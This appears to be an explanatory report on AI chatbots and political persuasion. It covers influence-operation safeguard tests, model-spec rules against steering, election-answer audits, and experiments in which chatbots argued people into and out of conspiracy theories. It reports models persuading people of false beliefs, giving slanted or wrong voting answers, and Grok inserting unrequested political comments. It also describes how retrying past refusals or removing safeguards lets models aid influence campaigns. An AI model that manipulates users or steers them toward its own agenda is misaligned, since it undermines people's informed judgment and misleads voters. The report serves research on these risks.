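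The models did worse in simulated conversations that followed the tactics of influence operations step by step, such as inventing personas and fabricating content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. A persistent operative could exploit those failures. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time, or 46% if the chance were 6%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again. Anthropic also adds monitoring and further instructions when it releases a model, and can close an operative's account.

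Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

These tests count requests and don't measure reach. A request that gets through could produce a post seen by nobody or by millions. A few of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected accounted for most of the views, so a provider that halved the number of fakes made with its tools could reduce views by much more or much less than half. The tests also can't show how many operatives would write the posts themselves or use another company's model after a refusal.

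OpenAI has offered to work with social media companies that want to use provenance marks when deciding which civic content to recommend. If platforms also published view counts for marked files, each provider could learn how far content from its generator spread, except for files that had lost their marks.

### Rules against steering

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI prohibited its models from trying to influence people "in pursuit of an agenda of its own." Its examples of steering included "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints." The rule therefore covers the slanted search summaries and the shopping chatbot in the experiments, which mostly left things out. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to help people reach their own conclusions "rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint."

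OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the firmest prohibitions unchanged. The new version warns that a model that privately decides what a person really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment."

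These rules restrict a model's own agenda more than the agenda of a company that builds a product on the model. In one example from the 2025 version, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI treats the one-sided answer as correct and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, though it prohibits some forms of intentional deception. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside developers are not allowed to introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits to never intentionally compromising objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

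Providers could close part of the gap by requiring disclosure. The 2025 version barred models from quietly following instructions in a way that would mislead the user, but it made an exception for instructions marked confidential, and a covert persuader would mark them that way. A provider could instead require a notice in any product that instructs a model to argue for one side of a political or health question. It could enforce this more easily than a platform could, because the developer's instructions pass through its servers, while a platform has to guess the purpose of a post. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, such a notice roughly halved the effect of a persuasive conversation. The notice would have to stay rare to keep working, because people might stop reading it if every app with a point of view had one, including apps for debate practice.

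### Even-handedness and outside audits

Anthropic also tests whether a model treats opposing political views alike. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores badly. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and questions so that others can repeat the test.

A chatbot can pass such a test and still give different people different answers, because it may remember their earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit of this by a group at Princeton University. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers measure how much a chatbot's answers vary even when the memory setting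 stays the same. Two AI judges rated each answer's partisan slant without knowing whether it was personalized.

In preliminary results, answers moved 0.10 SD toward the user's own party when memory was on, a small shift of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The SD is the spread of the answers, not of people's opinions, so the figure isn't comparable with the effects of persuasive conversations. The slant came from what the answers emphasized, and the judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The audit didn't measure whether the slant changed anyone's views. Any effect would probably be to make people surer of the side they already favored.

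Outside audits can also catch errors that a company's own tests miss. In April, Anthropic reported that its two models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, but searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, describes an October test of seven AI products that the Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong on about one in three voting questions and ChatGPT on one in ten. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots gave lists of candidates to vote for. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed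 parts of the findings.

An audit can go out of date quickly. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that chatbots' ratings varied more between days than between two runs on the same day. For several models, ratings of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. That is smaller than the same-day gap between those models and others (0.67 to 0.88 points), but large enough that an audit from April may not describe the same product in October.

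A model's answers can change because the company updated the model or because the news changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes a way to tell these apart. Its 12,638 questions included some whose correct answers should stay the same throughout a campaign, such as the date of the election. If a model's answers to those questions change, the likely cause is an update to the model.

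### Instructing a model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots can argue people into false beliefs, and whether simply instructing them to be accurate prevents it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. The models were allowed to make things up, except in the test of the accuracy instruction.

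| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, most models argued people into the theories about as well as out of them. People rated GPT-4o's arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against one. But arguing against a theory produced more of the largest changes and had much more influence on what people said they would post online.

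The accuracy instruction cut the increase in belief by roughly two thirds and left the arguments against the theories about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in that 15%. When the model did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than it had been without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model switching sides, but their figures imply that weaker arguments account for nearly half of it. If the other 85% of conversations had raised belief by 11.9 points, the average without the instruction, the overall increase would have been about 8 points, not 4.6.

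The remaining 4.6 points came mostly from true statements that the model arranged misleadingly. A rule requiring accuracy would not stop a chatbot from telling a vaccine-hesitant parent about the doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, the accurate story that Allen and colleagues estimated did so much harm on Facebook. A provider would also need a rule against leaving out context.

Even without an accuracy instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved much like the constrained model. It mostly did not follow instructions to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points. So a provider can build this resistance into a model, although the providers of the other three models had not done so.

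An accuracy rule suits conversations people seek out, because the provider can apply it to everyone who uses its assistant. People who ask about something they are unsure of resemble these participants, who picked the theory themselves, although the researchers set up the conversation. But a developer that wants to mislead people will not add such a rule, so the provider has to train it into the model or give it priority over the developer's instructions.

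The safeguard does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run with their own instructions, and retrain to ignore safeguards. GPT-4o was about as persuasive without its safeguards as with them, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model considerably more persuasive.

An instruction to a model can't change a post that is already in people's feeds. The provider can only help people who ask its assistant about the post. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to below its starting level. But that correction came minutes later and told people that the AI had misled them, and someone who scrolls past a false post may never ask about it.

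### Counting persuasion in ordinary use

In most persuasion tests, researchers instruct a model to persuade and measure how far people's views move. The total effect in ordinary use also depends on how often the model argues for a side unasked. Suppose one assistant moves people by 12 points when it argues for a side but does so unasked in one conversation in 100,000, while another moves them by 6 points but does so in one in 1,000. The first would look twice as dangerous in a test, but the second would have 50 times the average effect per conversation in ordinary use.

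Providers could draw a random sample of conversations and count how often the assistant offered an unrequested political opinion or gave a one-sided answer. They are better placed to measure this than pollsters, whose estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40% depending on how the question is worded, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. Anthropic already publishes the share of Claude conversations that concern elections, but that figure doesn't measure how often the answers are one-sided.

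Counting rare events is difficult, however. If an assistant steers people in 100 of a million conversations, software that wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read the flagged conversations, which raises privacy problems. Slanted answers are even harder to count, because reviewers have to agree on what a balanced answer would include.

A low count also applies only to the period it covers. Grok began inserting comments about South Africa into its replies in May 2025, so a count from April would have given no warning. Tests that instruct a model to persuade show how much damage such a change could do. They are also a better guide than counts to misuse by customers who write their own instructions, and the only practical guide for open-weight models, whose conversations providers can't see.

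Outsiders can't easily count cases of steering. If 160 volunteers each shared 50 conversations, auditors would have 8,000 to read, and would expect to find less than one case of steering that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. To check a provider's figures, auditors would need access to a sample of its records.
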